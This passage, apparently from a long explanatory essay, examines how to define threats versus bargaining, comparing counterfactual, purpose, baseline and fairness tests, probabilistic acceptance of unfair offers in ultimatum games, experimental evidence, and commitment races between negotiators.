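| **Target yields** | −30, 30 | −30, 30 |

If the target will refuse whatever happens, the threatener's best response is to threaten only people who yield, so he leaves her alone. If the threatener will threaten everyone whatever happens, her best response is to yield and lose 30 instead of 100. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the problem for agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might predict that the target will refuse and so make no threat, but on the face of it, the opposite outcome seems just as plausible.

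The target might reply that she isn't threatening anyone, only describing herself. Perhaps she has changed so much that she would now rather suffer the harm than give in. Refusing is then no longer worse for her, so her announcement is a warning. But a threatener can say the same about himself, and so can the house buyer in Schelling's example. Once he has placed his bet, his statement that he won't pay more than $16,000 is a warning. A seller who ignored threats but listened to warnings would therefore sell him the house for $16,000.

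The symmetry shows that "ignore all threats" can't protect everyone if everyone follows it. If a threatener may ignore the target's refusal for the same reason she ignores his demand, the rule doesn't determine who gives way. She also can't assume that a rational opponent will adapt to her, since he might expect her to adapt to him.

The two policies still differ. If the threatener and the target had never met, each would have had a payoff of 0. The target's policy, when it works, keeps both payoffs at 0, while the threatener's makes her 30 worse off. She therefore has a reason to resist that doesn't depend on who committed first, although it doesn't guarantee that he will back down.

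In haggling, the same comparison doesn't favour either side. A buyer who won't pay more than $14 leaves the seller no worse off than if they had never met, and a seller who won't take less than $16 leaves the buyer no worse off either. Each wants a larger share of a surplus that neither has yet, so a threat-ignorer who wants to trade needs some other reason to accept one price and refuse another.

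## Which threats to ignore: narrower definitions

A threat-ignorer could refuse a kidnapper and still do business with a shopkeeper if she had a narrower definition of the threats she ought to ignore. The proposals mostly come down to four tests. Six cases help to compare them:

- A kidnapper will kill his hostage unless the family pays. Killing the hostage would gain him nothing and add to his punishment.
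- An honest seller won't take less than $10, because she would lose money below that.
- A bluffing seller has the same limit of $10 but says that she can't go below $16. If the buyer held out, she would give in.
- Workers go on strike for higher pay. They lose wages and their employer loses output.
- The responder in an ultimatum game will reject anything less than $5 of the $10.
- A boulder rolls towards a car, and the driver can swerve.

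A good definition would let an agent refuse to give in to the kidnapper or the bluff, accept the honest seller's limit as a fact, split the $10 equally, and get out of the boulder's way. People disagree about how the agent should respond to the strike.

### Would he do it anyway?

The counterfactual test is whether someone would still carry out the announced act if he knew that the target would never respond. If he wouldn't, the target's reputation for ignoring threats may stop him, but if he would, ignoring him achieves nothing. A bank repossesses houses because it wants its money back, so a borrower who treated its letters as threats and ignored them would lose her home. Similarly, the driver should swerve because the boulder will keep rolling whatever his policy is.

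Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, turned this idea into a formal definition. In blackmail, one person commits to do X unless another does Y. X is against his own interests, so he wouldn't do it if he knew that she would never do Y, and she would prefer that he hadn't made the commitment. This definition covers a man who threatens to publish love letters that would embarrass both him and a woman unless she pays him. But it also covers a seller who values an item at £9 and commits to reject any offer of £10 or less. Armstrong admitted that he couldn't formalise the difference between the two cases. He wanted to do so because he was looking for decision theories that resist blackmail but can still negotiate.

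Armstrong wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place. The forum's reference page on the topic, Ravid and Raemon's *Blackmail / Extortion*, defines blackmail as coercion by threatening to reveal information, and extortion as the more general practice of threatening people to get something from them. Armstrong uses "blackmail" for both.

The counterfactual test doesn't quite match ordinary usage. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, Armstrong asked readers for test cases, and one reader described a baron who could sell a countess's letters to a newspaper for $100,000 but offers them to her for $50,000. Most people would call this blackmail, but he would sell the letters to the newspaper if she refused, so she gains nothing by being known to refuse. If he had to pay to get them published, she would benefit from committing to refuse. The test is therefore better at identifying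 threats worth ignoring than threats that are wrong to make.

Armstrong's test case is a man who agrees to build a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour, because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, and the customer prefers black. The builder then commits to painting the car green unless the customer pays him another £10. One reader replied that this is blackmail, because the builder would have no reason to use green paint if the customer were a rock. Armstrong asked what the reader would say about an automated rock that offers £10 whenever someone mentions green paint.

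This objection is serious because "never responding" is undefined until someone specifies what the target does instead. A buyer who doesn't respond to the seller's claims might always offer $11, or he might always pay the asking price. The bluffing seller would drop her claim to a $16 limit if she knew she was facing the first buyer, but not the second.

The test also gives awkward results when other people are watching. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong describes an extorter with twenty targets, who may want one of them to resist so that he can frighten the other nineteen. Suppose he has compromising photographs of each target, demands $30 from each, and loses $10 if he publishes one target's photographs. If publishing them makes each of the others 2 percentage points more likely to pay, he gains 19 × 0.02 × $30, or $11.40, on average. He would publish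 them even if he knew that this target would never pay, so his announcement to her isn't a threat by the counterfactual test.

One could apply the test to all twenty targets together, since he would have nobody to frighten if none of them ever paid. But each target controls only her own policy. With these numbers, refusing protects her only if he knows that at least three of the other nineteen will never pay either, because his gain from publishing would then be $9.60 or less.

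A threatener could also try to pass the test by changing himself. He might learn to enjoy hurting people who refuse him, or send an employee who has no authority to relent. Some defenders of ignoring threats reply that the test should then apply to that earlier choice: would he have changed himself if he had known that his target would never respond? On this view, a boulder that someone pushed to extract a payment is a threat, while a boulder that came loose in the rain is not. The distinction makes sense, but a driver who can't tell the two apart can't use it to decide what to ignore, and both boulders are equally dangerous to him.

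### Is the harm the point?

Under the purpose test, announcing an act is a threat if the person would not choose the act were it harmless to the target. This test deals better with the extorter who has an audience. Publishing one target's photographs frightens the other nineteen only because it hurts her, so his announcement is a threat even though he would publish them anyway.

However, recognising the threat doesn't help her much, because he will publish the photographs if she refuses. The same is true of a man who wrecks his neighbour's garden out of spite. He does it because it hurts her, but he would do it whether or not she responded. The purpose test comes closer to describing what is objectionable about these people, but the counterfactual test is a better guide to whether ignoring them will help.

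Both tests also count some reasonable behaviour as a threat. Rejecting $1 is worthwhile for the responder only because it costs the proposer $9 and he would rather offer more than lose it. Another example is a woman who will kick and scream if anyone grabs her purse. Struggling with a thief is dangerous, and she might well let go if she knew that it would never deter one. Both tests therefore count her resistance as a threat against every potential thief. She differs from the kidnapper because the purse is already hers, but neither test depends on who owns what.

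### Worse off than what?

A reader of Armstrong's 2013 post suggested that a threat to publish letters leaves the target worse off whether she gives in or refuses, whereas a buyer who refuses a seller's offer is back where he started. This is a baseline test, which compares the target's position with what would have happened otherwise. The baseline can differ from the disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no deal. In a kidnapping, the disagreement point is that the hostage dies, but the baseline is that he is safe at home. In a sale, the two are usually the same.

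The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic definition of a threat in his 1969 essay "Coercion". A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of the target's action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better.

"Expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every day, and who promises not to beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is better for the slave than what usually happens but worse than what he is owed. Nozick uses whichever baseline the target prefers, here the moral one, so he counts the proposal as a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts his reverse case, in which a drug dealer who normally charges an addict $20 for a dose demands that the addict also do something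 disagreeable. Perhaps the dealer morally ought to supply nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this is also a threat.

Nozick chooses the baseline that the recipient of a proposal prefers. In haggling, each side receives proposals from the other. Suppose that similar objects usually sell for $13, but that $15 would be fair. The buyer prefers the usual price, so a seller who insists on $15 is threatening him. The seller prefers the fair price, so a buyer who insists on $13 is threatening her. If they both ignore threats, there is no sale.

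*Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they would normally have been, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead. One way to apply it is to ask how the target would have fared if they had never met the person making the proposal. The merchant's customers are no worse off than if he had never opened a shop, while the hostage's family is far worse off than if there had been no kidnapper.

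This version permits very hard bargaining. Armstrong imagines someone who owns a bauble that can save a civilisation from destruction, and who will sell it only for 99.9% of everything the civilisation has. Its people would all have died if they had never met him, so by this definition he isn't threatening them. An agent that ignores only threats of the defined kind has no defence against him, and he can take nearly the whole surplus.

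In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong builds the baseline into a model with four outcomes. The extorter can let the default happen, which means leaving the victim alone. If he makes a threat, the victim can surrender or resist, and if she resists, he either carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong calls it extortion when:

1. Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
2. Surrender is worse than the default for the victim.
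3. Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default.
4. Carrying out the threat is worse than the default for the victim.

An example from *Factors of extortion scenarios* meets all four conditions. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob surrenders, she has $11,000, her best outcome, and he has $9,000 instead of $10,000. If she presses the button, she has $9,500, less than if she had not pressed it, and he has nothing.

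Suppose a seller who would accept as little as $10 insists on $16 from a buyer who would pay up to $20. Whether this is extortion under these conditions depends on the default, even though her words and their payoffs are the same either way. If the default is no sale, she isn't extorting him, because paying $16 leaves him $4 better off and walking away leaves him where he was. If the default is a sale at $15, which would give each of them $5, then paying $16 is worse than the default for him, and no sale is worse than the default for both of them. All four conditions then hold, so she is extorting him.

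### Asking for more than a fair share

The fairness test is whether the demand exceeds a fair share of what the two people can gain together. Oscar Cunningham proposed it in reply to Armstrong's 2013 post. If the owner of an object values it at £9 and the buyer values it at £1,000, they have £991 to divide, and an agent can resist exploitation by insisting on a fair share of that. He argued that blackmail has the same structure, because both people gain if the letters stay secret. But in blackmail one division stands out, in which the blackmailer destroys the letters and asks for nothing, and any demand for money goes beyond that.

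This depends on choosing the right division. In the earlier example used to calculate when refusing is worthwhile, the target would lose 100 and the threatener 10 if the threat were carried out, so together they gain 110 by avoiding it. An equal split would give each of them 55, which means the target would pay 45, and a demand for 30 would look generous. Cunningham gets the right answer because his fair division leaves each person with what they had before the threat, so the fairness test also needs a baseline.

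The fairness test also gives different results from Armstrong's model. Armstrong points out that people can extort fair treatment, and that many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would count as extortion if the status quo were the default. Under the fairness test they wouldn't, because the protesters demanded no more than they were owed.

Readers of *Planecrash*, an online novel co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, have discussed the same problem. One of its main characters comes from dath ilan, an imaginary civilisation whose people learn as children not to give in to threats. A reader asked whether "I will reject any offer below 50%" and "I will ignore all threats" are themselves threats. Nobody in the discussion gave a precise definition, but another reader answered that "threat" is a loose translation of a much more precise mathematical concept in dath ilan, and that the mathematics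 needed to define it may not exist in the real world.

The same reader did suggest a rough guide: a threat is an attempt to get more, at other people's expense, than the best-coordinated rational agents could get. By this standard, insisting on half isn't a threat, but it comes very close. If the proposer had to pay 10 cents to take part, only $9.90 would be left to share, and a responder who insisted on $5 would be asking for more than half. Another reader noticed that the novel's own policy for unfair offers meets the textbook definition of a threat, and guessed that Yudkowsky's definition must refer to fairness. If so, the missing concept depends on a definition of fairness, which is also missing.

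### The six cases compared

The table shows which cases count as threats under each test. For the sale and the ultimatum game, an equal split counts as fair and the baseline is no deal.

| Case | Counterfactual | Purpose | Baseline | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidnapper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest seller, limit of $10 | No | No | No | No |
| Seller bluffing about a $16 limit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the buyer knows her real limit |
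| Strike | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the baseline is work at the old wage | Depends on the fair wage |
| Responder who demands half | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Boulder | No | No | Yes, unless the test covers only proposals | No demand to judge |

All four tests handle the easy cases, the kidnapper and the honest seller, correctly, but the counterfactual and purpose tests fail on the responder. A proposer who used either test would ignore her demand and might lose the whole $10, which is the problem a narrower definition was supposed to solve.

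The baseline test fails on the bluff, because paying $16 still leaves the buyer better off than no sale, even though he could have paid less. Read literally, the test would also have the driver ignore the boulder, because it leaves him worse off than on a normal day. Nozick's version avoids this problem because it applies only to proposals.

The buyer can use the fairness test to identify the bluff only if he already knows it is a bluff. If he believes the seller's limit is $16, he thinks they have only $4 to share and that a price of $16 gives her no gain. A price of $18 would look to him like an equal split.

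The counterfactual and fairness tests work better together. Suppose an agent ignores a threat only if the other side is demanding more than a fair share and wouldn't carry out the threat against someone who never responds. She then refuses the kidnapper and the exposed bluff, but deals with the honest seller and the responder, and swerves to avoid the boulder. Whether she gives in to the strikers depends on what a fair wage is. This is probably the best rule we can build from the four tests, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about what is fair.

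### When the parties disagree about the baseline

Such disagreements are common. Armstrong gives the example of a company that wants to cut pay. The union's baseline is the company's long-standing policy of paying well, while management's is a profitable company in a declining industry. Suppose the wage has been $20 an hour and management offers $18. The union hears a threat to close the plant unless its members accept less than they are owed, while management hears a threat to strike unless it pays more than the business can bear. If both ignore threats, the plant closes, although both might have preferred $19.

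Negotiators also have a reason to dispute the baseline. In one of Armstrong's examples, a negotiator says he has no objection himself, but isn't sure he can control his army when it arrives. He presents the attack as what will happen by default, and a payment as help in preventing it. In another example, two people trade water and food, and both will die if they don't reach a deal. If death is the baseline, almost any terms leave both better off, but it seems odd to measure fairness from an outcome that neither would allow.

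Philosophers haven't agreed on a single baseline either. According to *Notes to Coercion*, from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Alan Wertheimer holds that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. Game theorists have several competing formulas for a fair division.

The best reply is that people seldom have to work out a baseline from first principles, because convention supplies one. Property law settles who owns the purse, last year's contract is an obvious starting point for wage talks, and an equal split stands out when two strangers divide $10. Armstrong thinks having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their expectations and behaviour to it. He also expects that when many people deal with one another, they will reach a rough consensus on fairness that is a kind of average of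 their views.

This seems right for most everyday bargaining, and it explains why people can usually tell a shopkeeper from an extortionist without a definition. It works less well when the parties follow different conventions. In the Cuban missile crisis, as Armstrong describes it, the Americans took for granted that there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought it equally obvious that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey.

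## Accepting unfair offers only some of the time

When a proposer and a responder disagree about what is fair, a responder who rejects every offer below what she considers fair may get nothing, even if the proposer made his offer in good faith. If she accepts everything, he has no reason to offer her more than $1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Planecrash*, proposed that she accept an unfair offer some of the time, but not often enough for the proposer to gain by making it.

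Suppose she thinks that his fair share is F dollars, and he demands d dollars, which is more than F. If she accepts with probability p, his demand earns him p × d on average. That is less than his fair share as long as

p < F / d.

So she accepts with a probability slightly below F/d. The table shows what happens when they have $10 to divide and she thinks $5 each is fair. The averages use a probability of exactly F/d, so both players get slightly less than the table shows.

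| He demands | She accepts | His average | Her average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | just under 5/6 (83%) | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | just under 5/7 (71%) | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | just under 5/8 (63%) | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | just under 5/9 (56%) | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Refusing every offer under $5 would also stop him from gaining by making low offers, but she would get nothing whenever he made one. With the probabilistic rule, she gets an average of $3.33 when he offers $4, and he still has no reason to offer $4 instead of $5. If she accepted $4 any more often, he would make more on average by offering it than by offering $5.

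In *Planecrash*, children learn the rule by dividing 12 "jellychips" that two of them earned by solving a puzzle together. A child offered 5 of the 12 accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. If the offer is only 4, the probability is a little further below 6/8, so a greedier demand earns less than a modest one. The puzzle is sometimes harder for one child, so they can honestly disagree about who deserves more. Their teachers insist that a rejection isn't a punishment. Everyone knows that everyone else is following the rule, and nobody can gain by exaggerating their own idea of what is fair.

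The rule still requires some form of commitment, because a responder who rolls the die and gets "reject" on a $4 offer would be $4 better off ignoring the result. She has to bind herself, have a disposition that the proposer can recognise, or accept the updateless argument for following the policy she would have chosen beforehand. The proposer also has to know her probabilities, since he can learn very little about them from one rejection.

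### The 2013 version

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described an earlier version that didn't involve chance. Two players can earn 12 points each by cooperating fully, or 8 each by not cooperating. One will agree only to an arrangement that gives him 14 points and the other 9. She would gain a point by agreeing, but then anyone who could predict this would offer her the same bad terms.

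Now suppose he sincerely believes that 13 points for him and 11 for her would be fair. If she accepts, she gives other people a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky suggested that she could safely accept 10 points for her and 11 for him. Both get more than 8, but he gets less than the 12 points he would have earned by agreeing with her. The general principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if it leaves both sides worse off than the fair one would have.

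One reader suggested that she instead accept his terms at random 80% of the time, with each of them getting 8 points otherwise. He would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as he would have got on her terms, while she would average 10.4. The reply was that this is still exploitable, because she does worse than the fair result and he doesn't. The reader answered that she could make him do slightly worse too, by accepting slightly less often. This is the F/d rule for a game in which the players still get points without a deal. If he gets b without a deal, she accepts with a probability slightly below (F − b) / (d − b), which here is 4/5.

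Stuart Armstrong proposed in the same discussion that each player should get what the other considers fair for them. In the example, he would get 12 points and she would get 11, which is better for both than 11 and 10. However, his payoff would then depend only on her idea of fairness, so he would lose nothing by deciding that she deserves less. Another reader imagined "pirates" who choose whatever is worst for others when their own payoff is unaffected. Even a small penalty for unfairness gives a pirate a reason to be fair, which is why the rule uses a probability slightly below F/d instead of exactly F/d.

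Yudkowsky also warned that the penalty must account for the other side's alternatives. Selling someone half as many paperclips on worse terms won't deter him if he can buy the other half elsewhere. The probabilistic rule has the same problem. If a rejected proposer can immediately find another responder who follows the rule, he can keep demanding $9 until somebody accepts.

### The cost of an honest disagreement

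Suppose each player sincerely believes that he or she deserves $6 of the $10. The proposer demands $6. The responder thinks the proposer's fair share is $4, so she accepts with a probability just under 4/6. On average, he gets about $4, she gets about $2.67, and they lose about a third of the money. If she always refused, they would lose all of it.

He could do very slightly better by offering her $6 and keeping $4 for certain. But he thinks $6 is too much for her, and always conceding it would reward her for demanding it. If he is as concerned about exploitation as she is, he has a reason to hold out for $6 for himself.

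The average loss rises quickly the more their views of fairness differ. If each claims $5.50, they lose about 18% of the money on average. If each claims $7, they lose 57%, and if each claims $8, they lose 75%. The rule therefore works well for people whose ideas of fairness are close, but helps little when they disagree strongly.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the 2013 idea into a formal procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which she doesn't consider herself exploited. From the outcomes that are in every player's set, the procedure picks one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. In one example, two players could each gain 1 by cooperating fully, but each thinks she should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, she requires the other to fall below 0.8 by a tenth of her shortfall. The best outcome that both will accept gives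 each of them about 0.77, which is about 23% less than they would get by cooperating fully.

The rule doesn't define F. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asked only how to act on it. Two people can follow the rule without agreeing about what is fair, but each must already have a standard of fairness.

### Giving in to threats some of the time

Defenders of the rule have extended it to threats. The target works out what the threatener would have got from a fair arrangement, then gives in just rarely enough that making threats gets the threatener less than that on average.

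In a version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one goes straight, he gains 5 and the other loses 1, and if both swerve, neither gains anything. Tossing a coin for who swerves would be fair and give each driver an average of 2. Suppose one driver commits to going straight, and the other responds by swerving with a probability of 97%. He then averages 5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85, which is less than he would get from the coin toss. She averages about −4. If she always swerved, she would lose only 1, but he would gain 5 and so do better by committing than by tossing the coin. If she never swerved, she would lose 100.

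The rule's average loss looks small in this example because a crash is so bad for the driver who threatens it. In the earlier model of a threat, the threatener gains g if the target yields and loses k if he has to carry out the threat, so the target should yield with a probability just under k / (g + k), or just under 25% if g = 30 and k = 10. If he threatens her regardless and the threatened harm is 100, she loses about 82.5 on average, only a little less than the 100 she would lose by always refusing. If k is 90 instead, she can yield almost 75% of the time, and her average loss falls to about 47.5.

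So the rule helps most when the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat. In the earlier comparison, always refusing was better than always yielding only if fewer than 18% of the people she met would threaten her regardless. With the probabilistic rule, that limit rises to about 22% when k is 10 and about 38% when k is 90.

To choose the right probability, she has to know the threatener's payoffs. Suppose she yields 25% of the time because she thinks k is 10, but it is really 5. Threatening her then earns him 3.75 on average (0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 5). If she knows only that k is at least 5, she should yield less than one time in seven. If she knows nothing about his payoffs, the advice is never to give in.

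That advice assumes she knows she is facing a threat, and not a warning like the bank's or a boulder that came loose by itself. So she needs to know something about the other side's reasons before she can apply the rule.

People seem to respond to missing information in the opposite way. In an experiment based on the ultimatum game, *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* found that when players had less information, proposers made less generous offers and responders were more likely to accept unfair ones. The experiment involved offers of money rather than threats of harm, but a responder who can't tell how much the proposer is keeping has a similar problem.

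### How people treat low offers

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. If an equal split is fair, the rule tells a responder to reject just over a sixth of 40% offers, or about 17%. The average rejection rate is close to that, but it combines very different responses to high and low offers, so it doesn't show how often responders reject 40% offers.

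Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%. Acceptance falls as offers get smaller, and quickly approaches zero below 20%. Under the rule, responders would accept a 10% offer more than half the time. People therefore accept slightly unfair offers more often than the rule would have them do, and very unfair offers much less often.

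Proposers can take advantage of this. If 95% of responders accept $4 out of $10, a proposer who offers it earns $5.70 on average, compared with $5 from an equal split. Güth and Kocher say that proposers earn most by offering either an equal split or about 40%. But responders do notice small differences. In a large set of classroom experiments reported in *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020), they accepted equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones.

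The share on offer matters to people much more than the amount. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders reject less often when there is more money to divide, but that increasing the total by 48% reduces rejections only about as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point. The rule depends only on the share, so in this respect it is close to what people do.

Ideas of fairness also vary. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes a study in which almost half of the Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%. Güth and Kocher discuss experiments in which participants bid for their roles. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did. Hardly anyone then split the money equally, and offers were around a third of the total, as though people thought a proposer who had paid twice as much deserved twice as much. The puzzle in *Planecrash*,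 where one child sometimes has to work harder, raises the same issue.

Most responders in these experiments don't seem to randomise. Güth and Kocher find that people who reject an offer usually reject smaller ones too, as they would if each had a minimum they would accept. Since these minimums differ from person to person, a proposer facing a stranger still runs some risk of rejection.

Athanasiou, London and Zollman use this similarity in *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers* (2015). They imagine "Kantian" responders, who reject offers so low that accepting would degrade them, and "Hobbesian" responders, who accept any profit. If there are enough Kantians, proposers stop making insulting offers, and the Hobbesians benefit too. The argument also applies to one person who is torn between the two views and sometimes rejects insulting offers, so she has a reason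 not to become entirely Hobbesian. In the $10 game, a proposer who could get $5 for certain has no reason to demand $9 if more than 4/9 of responders always reject that demand, or if every responder rejects it with a probability above 4/9.

### How rejection could survive

Costly rejection can survive through evolution even when nobody plans it, though one might expect people who reject money to lose out to people who don't. The philosopher Brian Skyrms discusses the ultimatum game in *Fairness and commitment* (2014), part of a book on the evolution of the social contract.

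In an evolutionary model, strategies that earn more become more common. Suppose proposers demand either $5 or $9 out of $10, and 60% of responders reject the demand for $9. Greedy proposers earn an average of $3.60, while fair ones earn $5, so greedy proposers become rarer. A responder who rejects a greedy demand loses $1, but she faces such demands less and less often. Once they disappear, her willingness to reject them costs her nothing. The model can therefore settle on a mix of responders who would reject greedy demands and responders who would accept them.

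The outcome depends on how many responders reject unfair offers at the start. If only 30% reject the demand for $9, greedy proposers earn $6.30 on average and take over, and the rejecters keep losing money until they die out. Mistakes can also undo a fair outcome. If a few proposers are always demanding $9 by accident, rejecters earn slightly less than pushovers, and their share can slowly fall below the 4/9 needed to deter greed.

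The evolutionary model only partly resembles Yudkowsky's rule. Both rely on enough rejection to make greed unprofitable, but nothing in the evolutionary model adjusts the rate of rejection to the size of the demand. Similarly, the experiments show that many people will give up money to reject unfair offers, but not that they decide how often to reject by working out what would deter a proposer.

### Opponents who don't respond to incentives

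Some proposers will demand $9 whatever the responder does. Against such a proposer, a responder who always accepts gets $1, one who follows the rule gets about $0.56 on average, and one who always refuses gets nothing.

Defenders reply that a responder should also judge a policy by how it does against proposers who adjust to it. Suppose a share u of proposers always demand $9, while the rest demand $9 from someone who always accepts but only $5 from someone who follows the rule. Following the rule then earns her an average of 5 × (1 − u) + 0.56 × u, which is more than $1 as long as u is below about 90%. Always refusing the $1 beats always accepting it only if u is below 80%. So in an ultimatum game, the rule is worth following even if most proposers are unresponsive, because rejecting $1 costs so little. The rule is much harder to defend when refusing could get the target killed.

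A proposer can also exploit the rule if he can make a second offer. He could demand $9, which she accepts 5/9 of the time, and offer her $5 if she refuses. He would average about $7.20 and she would average about $2.80. She can avoid this by rejecting every unfair offer except his final one, and rolling the die only for that.

But it can be hard for a seller to know which offer is the last. A buyer might walk away, find that his alternatives are worse than he thought, and come back with a better price. If the seller refuses to reopen negotiations, they both miss out on a good deal. If she agrees, other buyers have a reason to start low and later pretend that their alternatives turned out to be worse. Nobody in the debate has given a general way to tell buyers who are pretending from those who aren't.

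### Commitments that looked good beforehand

Yudkowsky argues that a proposer can't get around the rule by committing early. If he binds himself to demand $6, the responder still accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so he would have done better to ask for $5. In an online discussion about how advanced AI systems might bargain, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who has written about races to commit first, made the broader suggestion that an agent could have a firm constraint against letting others exploit it.

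Anthony DiGiovanni, who had criticised unyielding demands in his 2023 essay, doubted that accepting unfair offers only some of the time would work reliably, again because the other side may not choose a best response. Potential exploiters may already have committed for reasons that looked good at the time, such as fear of losing bargaining power by compromising. An opponent might even penalise an agent for having a standard of fairness that the opponent dislikes.

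Kokotajlo answered that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. By this definition, a rock can't be exploited, and someone who never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them. Others may still hurt her, but they won't gain by it. He accepted that resisting exploitation might therefore bring too much harm if enough people were already committed to hurting anyone who wouldn't surrender. He was optimistic about this overall but didn't think the problem was solved.

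DiGiovanni replied that, under this definition, someone who never concedes to bullies trivially can't be exploited, and that what matters is how to avoid the harm. He also rejected the idea that people who carry out ruinous commitments must be foolish, since they may have had good reason to expect a benefit when they made them. He granted that such commitments are probably rare, and now puts more hope in safeguards that limit the damage when two commitments clash.

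A proposer in the ultimatum game can easily be in this position. Suppose he believes that 70% of responders accept anything and the other 30% follow the rule. Committing to demand $9 earns him an average of $7.80 (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5), compared with $5 from an equal split. If he then meets someone who follows the rule, she gets an average of $0.56, although neither has made a mistake. Kokotajlo is right that the proposer gained nothing by being greedy in this meeting. But DiGiovanni's objection matters more for the responder, because the rule limits what he can gain from her without limiting what she can lose.

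Responders can reduce the problem by accepting less often than the rule allows. Suppose those who follow the rule accept a demand for $6 just often enough to give the proposer $4.90 on average. If he can't tell them from pushovers, demanding $6 earns him more than the $5 he'd get from a fair split whenever more than about 9% of responders are pushovers. If the rule-followers accept only 75% of the time, he averages $4.50 from them, and the demand earns him more only if over a third of responders are pushovers. But this stricter policy also loses more money when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair.

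### Changing one's mind about fairness

The children in *Planecrash* expect to reject fewer offers as they play, because they will come to share an idea of what is fair. But if a responder revises her standard after many failed deals, a patient proposer may be able to shift it in his favor.

Under this rule, he averages just under $5 per round when he demands $6, so being stubborn costs him almost nothing. Suppose that after ten rounds she decides he deserves $5.50. She now accepts his $6 demand almost 92% of the time, and he averages nearly $5.50 per round from then on. She has also borne most of the cost of the rejections that persuaded her.

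People may be open to this kind of pressure. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combines data from seven papers on repeated play with changing partners. Responders were more likely to accept a given offer if the one before it had been smaller, so a run of low offers might make a mediocre one look better. However, with experience they became more likely to reject low offers and to accept high ones, so they weren't simply becoming more willing to accept any offer.

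One defender of the rule answers that revising a standard of fairness makes sense for children who are learning how much effort different tasks take, but that adults bargaining with strangers probably shouldn't revise theirs at all, and certainly not towards an unequal standard that favours the other side. Refusing to revise protects them from manipulation, but if the two sides' standards are far apart, they keep losing money in every round. A critic points out that real negotiations involve many more issues than dividing $10, so standards could differ so much that the rule does almost as badly as never giving in.

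A responder can reduce the risk by being careful about why she changes her mind. If she learns that the proposer did twice as much of the work, she has a reason to give him more that doesn't depend on how stubborn he is. Learning how other people divide similar gains can give her another such reason, provided he can't influence what they do. His repeated demands are much weaker evidence, because he would make them whether he was sincere or just waiting for her to give way.

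## Committing first, and refusing to observe the other side's commitment

A responder who accepts unfair offers only some of the time can't deter a proposer who has already bound himself to demand $9. Both sides can anticipate this, so each has a reason to commit before the other. Since the 1980s, economists have built models of what happens when both try.

### When both sides try to commit

Suppose two parties have a sum of 1 to divide. Each can try to commit to taking 0.9, and each attempt has a 50% chance of binding the party who makes it, independently of the other. If only one party is bound, the other accepts the remaining 0.1. If both are bound, they make no deal and get nothing. If neither is bound, they split the sum equally.

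When both parties try, each is equally likely to get 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 or nothing, which averages 0.375. When only one tries, that party gets 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, which averages 0.70, and the other party averages 0.30. The table gives the first party's average, then the second's.

| | Second party tries | Second party doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| **First party tries** | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.70, 0.30 |
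| **First party doesn't try** | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Trying to commit gets a party 0.70 instead of 0.50 if the other doesn't try, and 0.375 instead of 0.30 if the other does. Trying is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the other party does. But when both try, they average 0.375 each, instead of the 0.50 they would get if neither tried, because a quarter of the time both are bound and the whole sum is lost.

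This is a worse trap than Chicken, where a driver who is sure the other will go straight does better by swerving. Here, a party who is sure the other will try to commit still does better by trying too, because the other's attempt may fail.

More reliable commitments bring back the logic of Chicken. If each party demands d and each attempt binds with probability q, trying is dominant when

d > (1 + q) / 2.

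When q is 0.5, any demand above 0.75 meets this condition. When q is 0.9, the demand has to be above 0.95, so an attempt to take 0.9 falls short. Someone facing that attempt would average 0.14 by staying uncommitted and only 0.095 by trying to commit too.

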